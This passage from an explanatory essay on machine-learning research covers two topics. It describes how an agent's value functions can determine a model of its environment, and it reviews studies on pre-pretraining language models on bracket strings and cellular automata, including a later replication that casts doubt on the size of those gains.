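An agent's values for a single goal may not determine where each action leads. If the reward on the line is at position 3, positions 2 and 4 are equally good, so the values fit both a world in which "right" from 3 leads to 4 and one in which it leads to 2. Adding a reward at 5 distinguishes the two worlds. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without chance, almost any single reward function is enough to determine where actions lead, though the symmetrical one on the line is an exception. When chance plays a part, the agent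 generally needs at least as many suitable goals as there are states.

In practice, fewer goals can be enough for an agent to learn an accurate model of its environment. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The agents' value estimates were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained inside that model did almost as well as possible on new goals, including reaching a given angular velocity, although the original agents had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

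This experiment gives better evidence than the theorem does that a few tasks can leave an agent with enough knowledge for many others. But the researchers extracted that knowledge and planned with it, using the agent's values, its policy and the reward functions. The experiment does not show that the agent could have used the same information to reach a target velocity by itself.

### Brackets before English

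A model can also perform well on a new task by using general mechanisms that it did not learn from the new domain. Researchers test this by training a network on artificial sequences before training it on ordinary text, a stage they call pre-pretraining.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on web text. In their most effective language, every opening bracket needs a later closing bracket of the same type, but pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". They trained a model with 160 million parameters on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. It predicted text better than a model that skipped the first stage, and better than one that used extra web text instead of brackets. With the bracket stage, a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss with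 33% fewer tokens in total.

Training on strings of random symbols made the network's later predictions worse, and training on repeating strings didn't improve them. Attention heads that the network developed while training on brackets remained important to its scores on grammar tests, so the benefit of that training seems to involve particular mechanisms.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained language models on sequences of 12×12 grids in which each cell had one of ten values. At every step, a single rule set each cell's next value from its neighbourhood. Each sequence had its own rule, given by a small random neural network, so the model could predict well only by inferring the rule from earlier grids. Models with up to 3 billion parameters that started with 164 million tokens of this data typically had 4% to 6% lower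 perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text, mathematics and code than models trained from scratch. Starting with the automata also gave better results than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Before moving to text, Lee and colleagues discarded the layers that convert tokens to activations and back. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, since resetting those hurt performance the most.

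Brackets and automata contain no facts about the people, places and objects that English text describes, so the benefit can't come from a model of those things. But practice on either could teach a network general ways to track states, which it would then apply to states it learns about from text. The state of a bracket string is the number of open brackets of each type, while the legal next brackets depend only on which types are open. "(" and "( (" are therefore different states in the same class of the next-token partition, like positions 2 and 3 on the line. In the automata, the state is the current grid, and the rule that updates it is hidden.

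### How much of the gain is real?

Later work casts doubt on the size of these benefits. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the automata experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found that automata training improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the scale of the token embeddings' random starting values, which alone improved the model without automata training by 9.0% and made the two models indistinguishable. They did not search again for the best amount of automata training under the new settings, so a smaller advantage might remain. Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out a different effect of initialisation, by giving untrained networks some of the simple weight statistics of trained ones.

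The bracket results are not robust either. According to Stern and colleagues, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reproduced the original gain but did not find it consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

Training on either brackets or automata in addition to text still helped a well-initialised model when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, replacing some of the text training with artificial data never lowered the loss on text, even when the alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens of text.

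Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models could still predict the artificial sequences. This ability started to decline as soon as training on text began, which they take as a sign that the models lose what they learned. This result and Hu and colleagues' finding that models use the same attention heads for bracket strings and grammar can both be right, because a network could forget how to continue bracket strings and still use those heads for grammar. Mixing the artificial sequences into the text throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not reliably improve text prediction.
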